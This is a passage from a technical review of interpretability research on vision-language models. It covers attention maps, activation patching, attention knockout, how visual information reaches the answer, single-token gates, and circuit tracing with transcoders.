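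The contrast locates objects only in some layers, and these differ between models. Fu, Huang and colleagues choose layers by how strongly a question redistributes attention within the picture, a measure that needs no labels. They call the whole method WhereBits. The table gives the share of questions for which the brightest token lay on the target, averaged over six models.

| Map | COCO objects | RefCOCO descriptions |
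|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Average attention | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Contrast, one layer chosen with labeled boxes | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| WhereBits | 0.72 | 0.67 |

When average attention missed the object, it landed on a sink 90 to 100 percent of the time, compared with 0 to 18 percent for WhereBits. So attention contains the object's location in most cases, and the poor maps come largely from how people combine the weights. But the COCO targets are fairly large, and WhereBits' score fell to 0.21 on V\*, a benchmark of small details in large pictures. The method also relies on the image coming first.

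A map can find the object without showing that the answer depends on it. The researchers tested for this dependence by removing parts of the picture in the order each map ranked them and tracking the probability of the original answer. WhereBits did best on COCO, but on TextVQA, where the model has to read writing in the picture, four other maps did better, including plain average attention. So the best map for locating something isn't always the best guide to what the answer depends on.

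Models can also learn attention that passes such a test. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) adds a component that selects image regions during reasoning. Masking the regions with the most attention lowered accuracy on V\* from 83.8 to 36.5 percent, about chance level, while masking the same number of random regions lowered it to 77.7 percent. This is strong evidence that the component's attention shows which regions the model relies on, but the result doesn't carry over to ordinary attention heads in other models.

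### Does a good map mean a good answer?

A sharp bright spot on the right object is little evidence that the model's answer is correct. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) measured how concentrated the attention was in LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL. Over 3,090 examples, the correlation between concentration and correctness was 0.001. The models still needed the regions they attended to, since masking the 30 percent of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 to 11.3 points.

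Concentration is a crude measure, because attention can be concentrated on a sink. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) reports a broader attempt to predict correctness from attention in the same three model families. When the models were pooled, classifiers with 11 attention features and access to the correct labels were accurate only 52 to 55 percent of the time. A more complex probe, trained for one architecture, ranked a right answer above a wrong one with probability 0.725. Attention therefore contains some evidence about correctness, but a person could not see it on a heat map.

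A model can also attend to the right part of an image and still answer wrongly. *Magnifying What Matters* (2026) examines models that read long texts from images. Their attention rose sharply on the passage with the evidence, almost as much when they answered wrongly as when they answered correctly. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes cases in which the attention map marks the right region but the model writes a wrong attribute. Both results fit the earlier probe studies, in which models often held the right information but failed to use it.

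By contrast, *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (2026) found that the relevant region of the image had a larger share of the strong attention links between visual tokens when the model answered correctly. The share was 13.1 percent for 100 right answers and 4.2 percent for 100 wrong ones, all to yes-or-no questions about objects. These links connect parts of the image to each other, not the question to the image, so the result doesn't directly contradict the others. Object size could also explain part of the difference, because a large object covers more tokens and is easier to recognize.

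## How does visual information reach the answer?

When LLaVA answers "Yellow" to a question about the color of a shirt, it produces the word at the last position of the prompt, but the color enters the model at the visual tokens. Only attention moves information between positions. It can move the color directly from the visual tokens to the last position, or indirectly through the question's tokens. An attention map can't establish which route the model uses, so researchers intervene with activation patching and attention knockout.

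### Patching and blocking

Activation patching starts with two inputs that have different answers. Suppose two photographs of the man differ only in his shirt, which is yellow in one and blue in the other. We run the model on both and store the internal vectors. Then we run it on the yellow photograph again, replacing the vectors at certain positions in one layer with those from the blue photograph, and let the remaining layers run as usual. If the model now answers "Blue," the vectors from the blue photograph contained the color in a form that the model uses. By repeating this for other positions and layers, researchers can find where the model carries the color at each stage.

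The restoration score measures how far a patch moves the answer. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, a study from July 2026, Salazar and colleagues define it as

$$\text{score} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}}(\tilde{y}) - P_{\text{original}}(\tilde{y})}{P_{\text{counterfactual}}(\tilde{y}) - P_{\text{original}}(\tilde{y})},$$

where $\tilde{y}$ is the right answer for the input that supplied the vectors, here "Blue." Say the model gives "Blue" a probability of 0.02 on the yellow photograph (the original), 0.92 on the blue one (the counterfactual) and 0.74 after patching. Then

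$$\text{score} = \frac{0.74 - 0.02}{0.92 - 0.02} = \frac{0.72}{0.90} = 0.80,$$

so the patch has closed 80 percent of the gap.

The score can make a modest effect look smaller than it is. If the patch had raised the probability of "Blue" to only 0.20, the score would also be 0.20. But the odds of "Blue" would have risen from 1:49 to 1:4, about 40 percent of the way on a logarithmic scale. Some researchers therefore report the logit difference, which is the difference between the model's raw scores for the two answers.

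Attention knockout needs only one input. For every pair of positions that the researcher wants to disconnect, the score before the softmax becomes minus infinity:

$$s_{ij} = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } i \text{ may not read from } j, \\ q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The blocked weights become zero, and the others grow so that the total is still one. If 30 percent of a word's attention in some head went to the image, blocking it multiplies the word's other weights in that head by 1/0.7, or about 1.43. In 2023, Geva and colleagues used this method on text models to trace how facts get from the subject of a sentence to the last position, and several groups have since applied it to images.

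Patching tests whether certain vectors carry the information that differs between two inputs, while knockout tests whether the model needs a connection. The two methods can disagree because information about the color may well pass through a connection the model doesn't need.

### Changing one thing in a photograph

Patching needs two inputs that differ in one respect. In text, researchers can swap a single word, but no edit to a photograph is as clean. They have tried several substitutes, and their results depend on which one they use.

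In *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023) asked BLIP about the colors of things in photographs and multiplied each image's 577 vectors by random noise with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5. These multipliers typically have a size of about four, and roughly 40 percent are negative, so the resulting vectors are unlike any that BLIP processed in training. They then restored single vectors from the clean run and computed a score like the one above. Restoring a vector had much effect only in the last of the twelve layers that combine the question with the image and in the last three layers of the part that writes the answer.

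Palit and colleagues suggested either that the image does not matter until the last layers or that the last layers override what earlier ones contributed. BLIP's design makes the second explanation plausible. Its text positions read the image through cross-attention in many layers, so if a researcher restores a vector in layer 3, later layers read the noisy image again and can undo its effect. The researchers also had to judge how much noise to add, because patching is trivial with too little noise and cannot restore the answer with too much.

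Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, replaced the noise with semantic image pairs, each made of two natural pictures that differ in one labeled property. In one pair, the first picture shows a puppy lying on grass and the second shows a goat lying on grass. Other pairs show faces with different expressions, or a modern and an ancient building. The question names both options, as in "Is this person feeling happy or angry?" The two pictures are separate photographs, so their backgrounds also differ. Golovanevsky and colleagues argue that this matters little because vision encoders recognize objects in many settings.

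Patching BLIP's feed-forward layers with these pairs showed strong effects in the middle layers, while patching with noise again showed them only in the last layer. Golovanevsky and colleagues take this as a sign that the pairs are more reliable, partly because studies of text models also find that middle layers matter. That argument is weak here because it assumes that models process images as they process text, which is the question at issue. A third method provides better evidence. An image generator repainted one part of a photograph, so that a man sitting on sand now sat on a chair. The generator sometimes added flaws such as extra fingers, but the patching results closely resembled those from the photograph pairs, which have different flaws, and did not match the results from noise.

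Salazar and colleagues controlled the difference between images more tightly. For questions about left and right, they mirrored the photograph, which keeps the objects, lighting and background but reverses the correct answer. Mirroring works for few other questions, so they also drew simple pictures of a colored shape in one cell of a three-by-three grid. To test shape recognition, they turned a circle into a square of the same color in the same place. To test location, they moved the shape and changed nothing else. These edits are as precise as swapping a word, but the pictures are much simpler than photographs, and the model may process them differently.

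Researchers can also corrupt the question and leave the image unchanged. In *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024) did this because they found it hard to restore LLaVA's correct answer after corrupting 576 visual tokens with noise. For a picture of Seattle's Space Needle, they asked which city "this building" is in, then replaced "this building" with "Taj Mahal" in the corrupted version, which makes the picture irrelevant.

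Both versions are natural inputs, but the method can detect effects only at text positions. The visual tokens come before the question, so they have the same vectors in both runs, and patching them changes nothing. The experiment therefore can't show whether the last position also gets information directly from the image.

### What heads do in BLIP and LLaVA

Golovanevsky and colleagues also patched single attention heads. They called a head universal if its effect was at least two standard deviations above the average on all three of their datasets. BLIP had three universal cross-attention heads. One mattered only when the image changed, one only when the text changed, and one in both cases. LLaVA had many more universal heads, of which twelve mattered only for image changes, two only for text changes and seven for both. (These counts come from the published paper and differ from the ICLR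 Blogposts review's account of the same comparison.)

Golovanevsky and colleagues looked at attention maps to find out what the heads do. The BLIP head that mattered in both cases attends to the object that a word names, and to the mouth when the word is an emotion. The vision-only head attends away from the named object, though it behaves differently on faces. The text-only head spreads its attention evenly and avoids a few patches that resemble attention sinks. In LLaVA, all seven heads that mattered in both cases behaved like this text-only head. The researchers conclude that BLIP's cross-attention links words to image regions, whereas LLaVA's self-attention does not.

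The patching results are good evidence that these heads affect the answer. Their roles are less certain because they were inferred from looking at maps. The conclusion about LLaVA seems too strong, since its maps show only what seven heads read from one position, the "Assistant:" marker before the answer. The twelve heads that responded only to image changes would be a more natural place to look for links between words and regions. Fu, Huang and colleagues also recovered object locations from self-attention in six models after canceling out the sinks.

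The sample is also selective, because the BLIP experiments used only questions that BLIP had answered correctly. BLIP gave the exact expected answer to only 16.1 percent of the questions in the dataset with the puppy and the goat, and LLaVA to 40.9 percent.

### Conflicting findings on LLaVA

Three groups studied the path from image to answer in LLaVA models in 2024 and came to different conclusions.

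When Basu and colleagues restored the outputs of single feed-forward layers in LLaVA, the first four layers had the strongest effect. When they tested the same language model on matching text questions without images, the important layers were 4 to 7, and they had to restore about five at once to see any effect. They conclude that multimodal models retrieve facts in earlier layers than text models do. But the first layers also encode the words in the question, so restoring them may bring back the reference to "this building," and the model may then look up the facts in later layers as usual.

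Basu and colleagues multiplied attention weights by the transformed value vectors to see where the image information came from. In the first layer, the words "this building" received most from the last 36 or so visual tokens, which cover about the bottom row and a half of the picture. They suggest that these tokens may summarize the image. They found that attention in layers 16 and 17 then carries information from the question's words to the last position.

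They also edited one early feed-forward layer to correct about 450 wrong answers. The average probability of the right answer rose from 0.07 to 0.82, and accuracy on unrelated questions fell by only 1.5 percent. Edits to middle and late layers worked less well. Early layers are therefore a good place to insert a fact, but a successful edit doesn't prove that the model normally retrieves the fact there.

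In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) tested which visual tokens a model needs to recognize an object. They chose simple photographs with one small target object and kept only those in which the model failed to name the object once noise covered it. This excluded photographs where the model could guess the object from its surroundings, such as a pillow from a bed. Then they replaced selected visual tokens with an average token computed from 50,000 other images. They used the average instead of zeros because visual tokens are vectors with large magnitudes, so a zero vector would be an unusual input for the model. The table shows how many of LLaVA-1.5's correct answers became wrong after the replacement.

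| Tokens replaced (average number) | Free descriptions | Yes-or-no questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the object (13) | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| On the object and a one-token border (33) | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Unusually long vectors (3) | 5% | 0% | 3% |
| Ranked highest by a gradient method (40) | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random (40) | 2% | 0% | 0% |

The accuracy drop of more than 70 percent reported in the abstract therefore requires removing the border as well. Removing only the tokens on the object left two thirds of the descriptions correct, which fits the earlier evidence that the encoder copies some information to neighboring tokens. Still, removing these 33 tokens reduced accuracy far more than removing 40 random ones, so the information stays close to the object.

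The exact percentages are uncertain. Neo and colleagues collected 4,318 images, but in the first two columns nearly every figure for LLaVA-1.5 is a multiple of 1/39, which suggests a sample of about 39 images. The drops followed the same pattern in a related model, LLaVA-Phi, but were larger.

Neo and colleagues then used attention knockout on 100 open questions such as "What is on the bed?" When they blocked attention from the last position to the visual tokens of the object and its border in layers 15 to 24, the model kept 82 percent of its performance. When they blocked it in all layers, the model kept 67 percent. They conclude that the last position extracts information about the object directly from its visual tokens in the middle and late layers.

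On the open questions, deleting the tokens made 87 percent of the correct answers wrong, while blocking the direct connection made only about a third wrong. In most cases, the information must therefore have reached the last position some other way, most likely through the question.

Neo and colleagues also tested whether there are summary tokens. They stopped the bottom row of visual tokens from reading any other part of the image, and performance didn't change. This doesn't rule out the summary tokens proposed by Basu and colleagues, though Neo and colleagues present it as a contrast with that work. Basu and colleagues saw the bottom tokens' large contributions in the language model's first attention layer, where the visual tokens contain only what the encoder put there. If the bottom tokens do summarize the image, the summary must have come from the encoder, and blocking attention in the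 language model would leave it intact. A simpler explanation for the large contributions is that these tokens are the closest to the question.

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, reached the opposite conclusion about the last position. (This is not the group that studied attention sinks.) They used knockout on four LLaVA models and six types of question, with about 920 examples of each type. For every layer, they blocked a connection in a window of nine layers around it and measured the relative change in the probability of the answer,

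$$\Delta = \frac{p_{\text{blocked}} - p_{\text{normal}}}{p_{\text{normal}}} \times 100\%.$$

In LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers, blocking the last position from reading the image had almost no effect. Blocking it in the middle layers from reading the question lowered the answer's probability by up to about 30 percent. Blocking the question's tokens from reading the image had the largest effects. The probability fell by about 60 percent on average when the window was centered on layers 0 to 4, and by about 21 percent around layer 10 for four of the six question types.

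Zhang and colleagues separated the image patches containing the relevant objects from the rest to see what information moved at each stage. The early drop came mainly from the rest of the image and the later one from the relevant objects. They infer that the question's tokens first collect general information about the image, then the details needed for the answer, and finally pass the result to the last position. Using the logit lens, they found that the answer appears there in lowercase around the middle layers and is capitalized later.

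The early stage may be less essential than a 60 percent drop suggests. When Fan and colleagues retrained the smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B to skip the first layers for visual tokens, it did no worse. A trained model may depend on an early transfer that it could have learned to do without. The smaller model also showed less of this early transfer in the knockout experiments.

*What's in the Image?* (2024) gives similar evidence for image descriptions. When the generated words could access the image only through the prompt's tokens, the descriptions still reached an F1 score of 0.4. When the generated words could access the image but the prompt's tokens couldn't, the model failed completely. The prompt's tokens therefore seem to hold a general description of the image.

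### Two routes, depending on the task

Salazar and colleagues suspected that the groups disagreed because they had used different tasks and relied on knockout. They compared three tasks in Qwen3-VL-4B, InternVL3.5-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. The model had to identify an object in the recognition task, its position relative to another object in the relations task, and its position in the picture in the localization task. The researchers kept only pairs in which the model answered correctly for both images.

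The main experiment used the same question for both images. The model received the original image, but at every layer the researchers replaced the question tokens' vectors with those from the counterfactual run. The visual tokens supported one answer and the text tokens another, so the model's answer showed which source it relied on. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-4B.

| Task | Images | Pairs | Answer follows text tokens | Answer follows visual tokens |
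|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Drawn shapes | 200 | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Recognition | Photographs | 61 | 3.3% | 96.7% |
| Relations | Drawn shapes | 200 | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| Relations | Photographs | 959 | 91.4% | 8.6% |
| Localization | Drawn shapes | 200 | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Localization | Photographs | 1,770 | 89.9% | 10.1% |

The model recognizes objects directly from the visual tokens, but information about spatial relations reaches the answer through the question's tokens. Patching one layer at a time also showed this difference. For recognition, the visual tokens kept a high restoration score deep into the network, and the text tokens had no effect in any layer. For relations, the visual tokens mattered in the early layers, then the text tokens, and finally the last position. Once the text tokens had the information, changing the visual tokens no longer affected the answer.

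For localization, the model used the direct route with drawn shapes and the text route with photographs. Salazar and colleagues suggest that because a photograph contains other objects, the model may first have to find the one in question, which isn't necessary in a drawing with a single shape. So even a clean synthetic test can lead researchers to a mechanism that the model doesn't use on ordinary pictures.

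Listing the allowed answers in the prompt shifted recognition toward the text route, although accuracy hardly changed. Rewording the question without listing options did not change the dominant route for any task. For relations between drawn shapes, for example, the share of answers that followed the text tokens stayed between 86.5 and 98 percent across four wordings.

The pattern also held in larger versions of Qwen3-VL. The 32-billion-parameter version followed the text tokens in 99.1 percent of relation questions about photographs and in none of the recognition questions. The effects were similar but somewhat weaker in InternVL3.5. Unlike the other models, LLaVA-1.5 used the text route for localization even with drawn shapes.

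These results explain much of the earlier disagreement. Neo and colleagues asked open questions about what an object is, the task with the clearest direct route. Three of the six question types Zhang and colleagues used list the options, as in "wood or metal," and the others ask about locations, comparisons or combinations of objects. Most of these kinds of questions favor the text route in the newer experiments.

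Patching, however, also puts the model in an unusual state, because no real picture would produce visual tokens that show a circle together with text tokens that encode a square. The recognition result for photographs comes from only 61 pairs of different photographs that share a question, such as "What is the person holding?" All the answers were single words or phrases, so longer descriptions may work differently.

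### When the model switches routes

Salazar and colleagues next tested whether a route that the model does not normally use could still supply the answer. They gave Qwen3-VL-4B an image of random noise and replaced the vectors of the question's tokens with those from a run with the real picture. In separate knockout experiments with the real picture, they blocked a connection in all layers. The table gives the accuracy with the noise image and the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for each blocked connection.

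| Task and images | Noise image, real text vectors | Last position can't read image | Question can't read image | Last position can't read question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, drawn | 100.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Relations, drawn | 100.0% | 0.0 | −10.5 | 0.0 |
| Localization, drawn | 100.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recognition, photographs | 81.9% | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Relations, photographs | 94.9% | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
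| Localization, photographs | 95.8% | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |

For recognition, the text tokens had no influence when the visual tokens supported a different answer. When the visual tokens did not, the text tokens were enough to identify every drawn shape and 81.9 percent of the objects in photographs. Patching shows that the model normally uses the direct route, but blocking that route does no harm because the model then uses the copy in the text tokens.

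The accuracy figures use the answer the model ranks highest on a fixed list, which may not be its first choice overall. For the location of drawn shapes, the model's first choice with the noise image was "center" in 399 of 400 cases, and the restoration score was 0.08. The model still ranked the correct direction above the three wrong ones every time. The restoration score can therefore be low even when the information is present.

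The last column is harder to explain. Preventing the last position from reading the question's tokens lowered accuracy on photographs by only 1.5 points, but the drop should be larger if relations go through those tokens. Salazar and colleagues suggest that the information may pass through special tokens, such as the markers around the user's turn, which they neither blocked nor patched. Golovanevsky and colleagues had found their strongest effects in LLaVA at one of these tokens, the "Assistant:" marker. The model may also have switched to the direct route.

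LLaVA-1.5-7B is a more serious exception. It recognized every drawn shape under normal conditions, but only 24.5 percent when the question's tokens had no access to the image, the same as with no image. Blocking the direct route lowered its accuracy by half a percentage point. Patching showed the direct route for recognition in LLaVA as well, although one would conclude from knockout alone that the model recognizes shapes through the question.

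Both results could be correct. Patching reveals only information that differs between the two pictures, and a drawing of a circle and a drawing of a square share almost everything except the kind of shape, including the number of shapes and their location. If the question's tokens have to collect this shared information before the last position can read the shape, swapping their vectors between the two runs would change nothing, while cutting them off from the image would ruin the answer. This would also fit the general impression that Zhang and colleagues describe in the early layers. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

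Knockout experiments are therefore better at showing that a model needs a connection than that it doesn't use one. If blocking a connection causes a large drop in performance, the model needs something that passes through it, though not necessarily the fact that the question asks about. A small drop shows only that the model can manage without the connection. So the finding by Zhang and colleagues that the question's tokens collect essential visual information is well supported, but their finding that the last position hardly depends on the image does not show that this position normally makes no use of the image. The same caution applies to experiments in which blocking attention sinks left accuracy unchanged.

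Earlier studies of text-only models also found backup components that take over when researchers disable the main ones, but performance usually suffers. In Qwen3-VL, the replacement was almost complete. One likely reason is that the model routinely copies visual information into the question's tokens, whether or not the task requires it, so the information is available in two places.

To establish which route visual information takes, researchers therefore need to combine knockout with patching between two natural images and patching into a noise image. The route also matters for correcting a model's errors. Some methods try to do this by making the last position attend more to the image, but doing so strengthens only the direct route and may do little for questions about spatial relations.

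### A single token as the gate

In some native multimodal models, most of the visual information reaches the text through one token. In *The Narrow Gate*, Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) compared two groups of models. The native models, Chameleon and Emu3, use discrete image codes and can generate images as well as text. The contrast group, LLaVA-OneVision, Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U, builds on finished language models. In every model, an end-of-image token marks where the image stops and the text begins.

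Serra and colleagues blocked attention from the text tokens to either this one token or all the image tokens before it. The table shows the scores for answering questions about pictures (VQAv2), writing captions (MS-COCO and Flickr30k) and naming the animal in a photograph (ImageNet). The measures differ between columns, so scores can only be compared within a column.

| Model | Text can't read | VQAv2 | MS-COCO | Flickr30k | ImageNet |
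|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | (nothing blocked) | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Chameleon-7B | End-of-image token | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Chameleon-7B | Image tokens | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Emu3 | (nothing blocked) | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Emu3 | End-of-image token | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Emu3 | Image tokens | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | (nothing blocked) | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
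| LLaVA-OneVision | End-of-image token | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Image tokens | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

In Chameleon, removing the end-of-image token does more damage than removing all the image tokens. The model names animals just as well without the image tokens, because the end-of-image token has already collected the visual information required for the task. In LLaVA-OneVision, Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U, removing the image tokens does more damage than removing the end-of-image token.

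Emu3 is a weaker case. Its captions depend more on the end-of-image token, but its answers to questions depend more on the image tokens. Serra and colleagues describe Emu3's losses as roughly 50 percent across tasks, but the table shows losses of about half on captions, 16 percent on VQAv2 and 31 percent on ImageNet. Questions often concern details, and a single token may not hold enough of them.

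Serra and colleagues also used patching, which helps because knockout alone could mislead here as well. They chose ten pairs of animals, with 100 photographs of each animal, and had each model complete the sentence "This animal is a." In one layer, they replaced the end-of-image vector with the one from a photograph of the other animal. In the layers where this worked best, the other animal became the more probable answer in about 90 percent of cases in Chameleon and 75 percent in Emu3. The replacement had no effect in LLaVA-OneVision.

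They also compared the full output before and after. If $p$ holds the word probabilities for the other animal's photograph and $q$ those after patching, the overlap is

$$\text{similarity} = \sum_i \min(q_i, p_i),$$

which is 1 for identical predictions. It reached 0.86 in Chameleon and 0.70 in Emu3. A patch to one vector thus made the model's predictions nearly the same as if it had seen the other picture.

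In Chameleon, attention weights alone would have pointed to the wrong token as the carrier of visual information. In the middle and late layers, the last token of the image itself receives 66 to 86 percent of the attention that text gives to the image. But Serra and colleagues found almost no similarity between the vectors for pictures of the same animal at that position. The end-of-image token, which comes right after it, received less attention in those layers, but its vectors grouped the pictures well by animal.

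A narrow gate makes a model easier to interpret because researchers who want to know what a caption is based on can start with one vector instead of hundreds. They can also change the model's interpretation of a picture without editing the picture. But anyone who manipulates the end-of-image token can control what the model reports. Serra and colleagues removed the gate by fine-tuning the models while blocking the text's access to that token. The models learned to send the information through other tokens, and their scores without the gate approached their normal scores.

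The cause of the narrow gate remains unclear. Serra and colleagues suggest that three factors contribute: training the model to generate images, training it from scratch on both kinds of data, and using image codes that describe local detail rather than meaning. Generating images is not enough to produce the gate, since Janus and VILA-U both do so without having one. VILA-U also uses discrete codes, so those are not enough either. All three factors occur together in Chameleon and Emu3. A native model that takes continuous vectors with richer meaning could help separate them, but Serra and colleagues did not test one.

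## Can a whole computation be traced from image to answer?

Patching and knockout can show which positions carry the color of the man's shirt, and in which layers, but not what the individual attention heads and neurons do or how one uses another's output. To find that out, researchers look for a circuit, which *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) defines as a minimal set of connected components that perform the computation for a task. In that study, a component is an attention head or a single feed-forward neuron at one position in the sequence.

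### The same task in words and in pictures

Vision-language models are often more accurate when a task is given as text than as a picture. To find out why, Nikankin and colleagues wrote text and image versions of five tasks. In the counting task, the model gets either a list of words ("car flower banana...") or an image of the same objects, and is then asked how many bananas there are. The other tasks ask for sums, the color of an object at a certain place in a scene, facts about a person or landmark, and the mood of a scene. They tested Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B.

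They paired each prompt with a counterfactual prompt that has a different answer. In principle, one could patch every component in turn and measure how the logit difference $D$ between the two answers changes. There are too many components for this, so they estimated each effect from a gradient,

$$E(u) = \big|(a'_u - a_u)\,\bar g_u\big|,$$

where $a_u$ and $a'_u$ are the component's activations in the two runs, and $\bar g_u$ is the rate at which $D$ changes with the activation, averaged over five points between the two inputs.

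They then kept the highest-scoring components and gave all the others their activations from the counterfactual run. The faithfulness of the resulting circuit is

$$F = \frac{D_{\text{circuit}} - D_{\text{none}}}{D_{\text{full}} - D_{\text{none}}},$$

where $D_{\text{full}}$ comes from the intact model and $D_{\text{none}}$ from a run in which every component has its counterfactual activation. Suppose the intact model scores the right answer 5 points above the other one, the fully replaced model scores it 5 points below, and the circuit gives a lead of 3.5 points. Then $F = 8.5/10 = 0.85$. Nikankin and colleagues took the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 0.8. On average, it contained 7 percent of the components for the text version and 15 percent for the image version, which has more tokens to process.

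The two circuits for a task shared only 18 percent of their components on average, on a scale where random circuits of the same sizes score zero. The overlap was close to zero at the positions that hold the words or the picture, 12 percent at the question, and 38 percent at the last position, where the model produces the answer.

Different components may still do the same job. Nikankin and colleagues tested this by swapping parts of the image and text circuits, for example by using the image circuit's question components while the model read the text version. Swapping the question components or the answer components hardly affected faithfulness, but swapping the components that process the words or the picture lowered it to the level of random components. This failure is fairly convincing because the test was lenient. A visual token has no matching word position, so the researchers let the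 swapped components act at every position of the words or picture.

The low overlap at the question is harder to interpret. If several components of a model do much the same thing, small differences in score determine which of them enter a circuit, so two circuits can differ even though the model could work with either set. Salazar and colleagues' fallback routes suggest that vision-language models do have redundant components. Attaching an encoder to a finished language model doesn't fully explain the separation, since Gemma 3's language model was the one in this group that learned from images during its original training.

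### Aligned too late, or aligned with another layer?

Since the two circuits differ mainly in how they process the words or the picture, Nikankin and colleagues compared the vectors at those positions. For each visual token $v_i$ at layer $\ell$, they found the most similar token $t_j$ in the text version at the same layer, and averaged over the $n$ visual tokens:

$$s_\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j\, \cos\big(v_i^{\ell},\, t_j^{\ell}\big).$$

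This score rose slowly and became high only in later layers, after the question's tokens had already collected much of their information. The visual tokens may therefore reach a useful form too late. To test this, the researchers ran the model once, stored the visual tokens from a late layer, and ran it again with those vectors inserted at an earlier layer. This back-patching raised accuracy on the image tasks by an average of 4.6 percentage points, closing about 32 percent of the gap to the text versions. The gains were uneven across the fifteen combinations of model and task. Pixtral gained 17.8 points on the mood task, about a quarter of the total gain, while Qwen2-VL gained 0.3 points on factual questions.

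The 32 percent figure is for the best pair of layers. In a model with 28 layers, the search covers 13 source layers, 15 destination layers and three window sizes, or up to 585 settings. The best of so many settings will look somewhat better than it is unless researchers choose and score it on different prompts. Back-patching also gives the visual tokens extra processing, because they pass through some layers twice. As a control, Nikankin and colleagues back-patched the text versions, and the gain was smaller in about 79 percent of cases. This supports their account, but the models were already more accurate on text and had less room to improve.

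Krojer and colleagues, using LatentLens, found readable matches for visual tokens at the input. This is compatible with Nikankin and colleagues' finding that visual tokens align too late, because the two studies measure different things. LatentLens compares a visual token with word vectors from several layers and counts a match with any of them, while Nikankin and colleagues compare it only with words at its own layer. A visual token at layer 2 could closely resemble the vector for "banana" at layer 16 but hardly resemble the one at layer 2. LatentLens would then return "banana" even though $s_2$ would be low.

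$s_\ell$ can therefore also rise without any change in the visual tokens, if the words move toward them. This seems to happen in Krojer and colleagues' frozen language models, because their visual tokens changed little over many layers. In Qwen2-VL-7B, which both groups studied, the visual tokens changed a great deal, so back-patching gives the early layers substantially different vectors. The component that all vectors of one kind share also complicates the interpretation of the rise. To find out how much of it comes from the picture's content, one would have to compare $s_\ell$ with the score for a text about some other picture.

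The strongest evidence for the "too late" account is therefore that back-patching changes answers. This suggests that some models would do better if visual vectors from later layers were available in earlier ones, though not necessarily because those vectors are more like text.

### From components to features

A list of heads and neurons doesn't explain what they compute. Sparse autoencoders offer features that are easier to name, but they describe a vector at one place in the model and not how a layer turns one vector into another. Transcoders fill this gap. Yang and colleagues trained one for each feed-forward layer of Gemma 3 4B. If $x$ is the vector that the feed-forward layer receives, the transcoder computes

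$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

and training minimizes the squared difference between $\mathrm{TC}(x)$ and the layer's true output. An autoencoder learns to return its own input, whereas a transcoder learns to imitate the layer. Each transcoder feature therefore has two directions: an encoder direction $e$ that determines what activates it, and a decoder direction $d$ that it adds to the residual stream. One can then ask how much the output of one feature contributes to the activation of a later one.

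Researchers trace a computation from image to answer by drawing an attribution graph for a single input. The method comes from work on text models, and Yang and colleagues adapted it to images in five steps.

1. Run the model on the picture and the prompt, replace each feed-forward layer with its transcoder, and record which features are active at each position. The part of a layer's output that the transcoder fails to reproduce stays in the graph as a separate error node.

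2. Freeze everything nonlinear at the values it had in this run. This includes the attention weights, the scaling factors in the normalization steps, and which features are on. What remains is a linear function of the active features.

3. Compute the edge from each source feature $s$ to each later feature or output word $t$:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t} = d_s^{\top}\, J_{s\to t}\; e_t,$$

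where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and the matrix $J_{s\to t}$ describes how a change in the residual stream at the source reaches the target through the frozen model.

4. Remove weak nodes and edges. The graphs usually keep fewer than 2,000 features.

5. Name the remaining features from examples, and group those that seem to do the same thing. This step is done by human experts, and its result is the circuit.

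Here is an edge in a model with only two dimensions. A feature for "yellow" at the sleeve's visual token has an activation of 5 and the decoder direction $(2, 0)$. A single head connects the sleeve to the last position. It gives the sleeve a weight of 0.25 and passes the vector on unchanged, so $J$ simply multiplies by 0.25. At the last position, a feature that favors the word "Yellow" has the encoder direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. Then

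$$w = 0.25 \times (2 \times 0.6 + 0 \times 0.8) = 0.3, \qquad A = 5 \times 0.3 = 1.5.$$

Because the frozen model is linear, the contributions to a feature add up to the feature's input, apart from fixed offsets. If the total is 2, the sleeve accounts for three quarters of it.

### What the frozen attention leaves out

This example takes the attention weight of 0.25 as given. In the real model, the weight depends partly on the query at the last position, which the word "shirt" in the question helps determine. Because the graph has no edges into attention weights, it can show that "Yellow" came from the sleeve, but not why the head attended to the sleeve rather than the sky.

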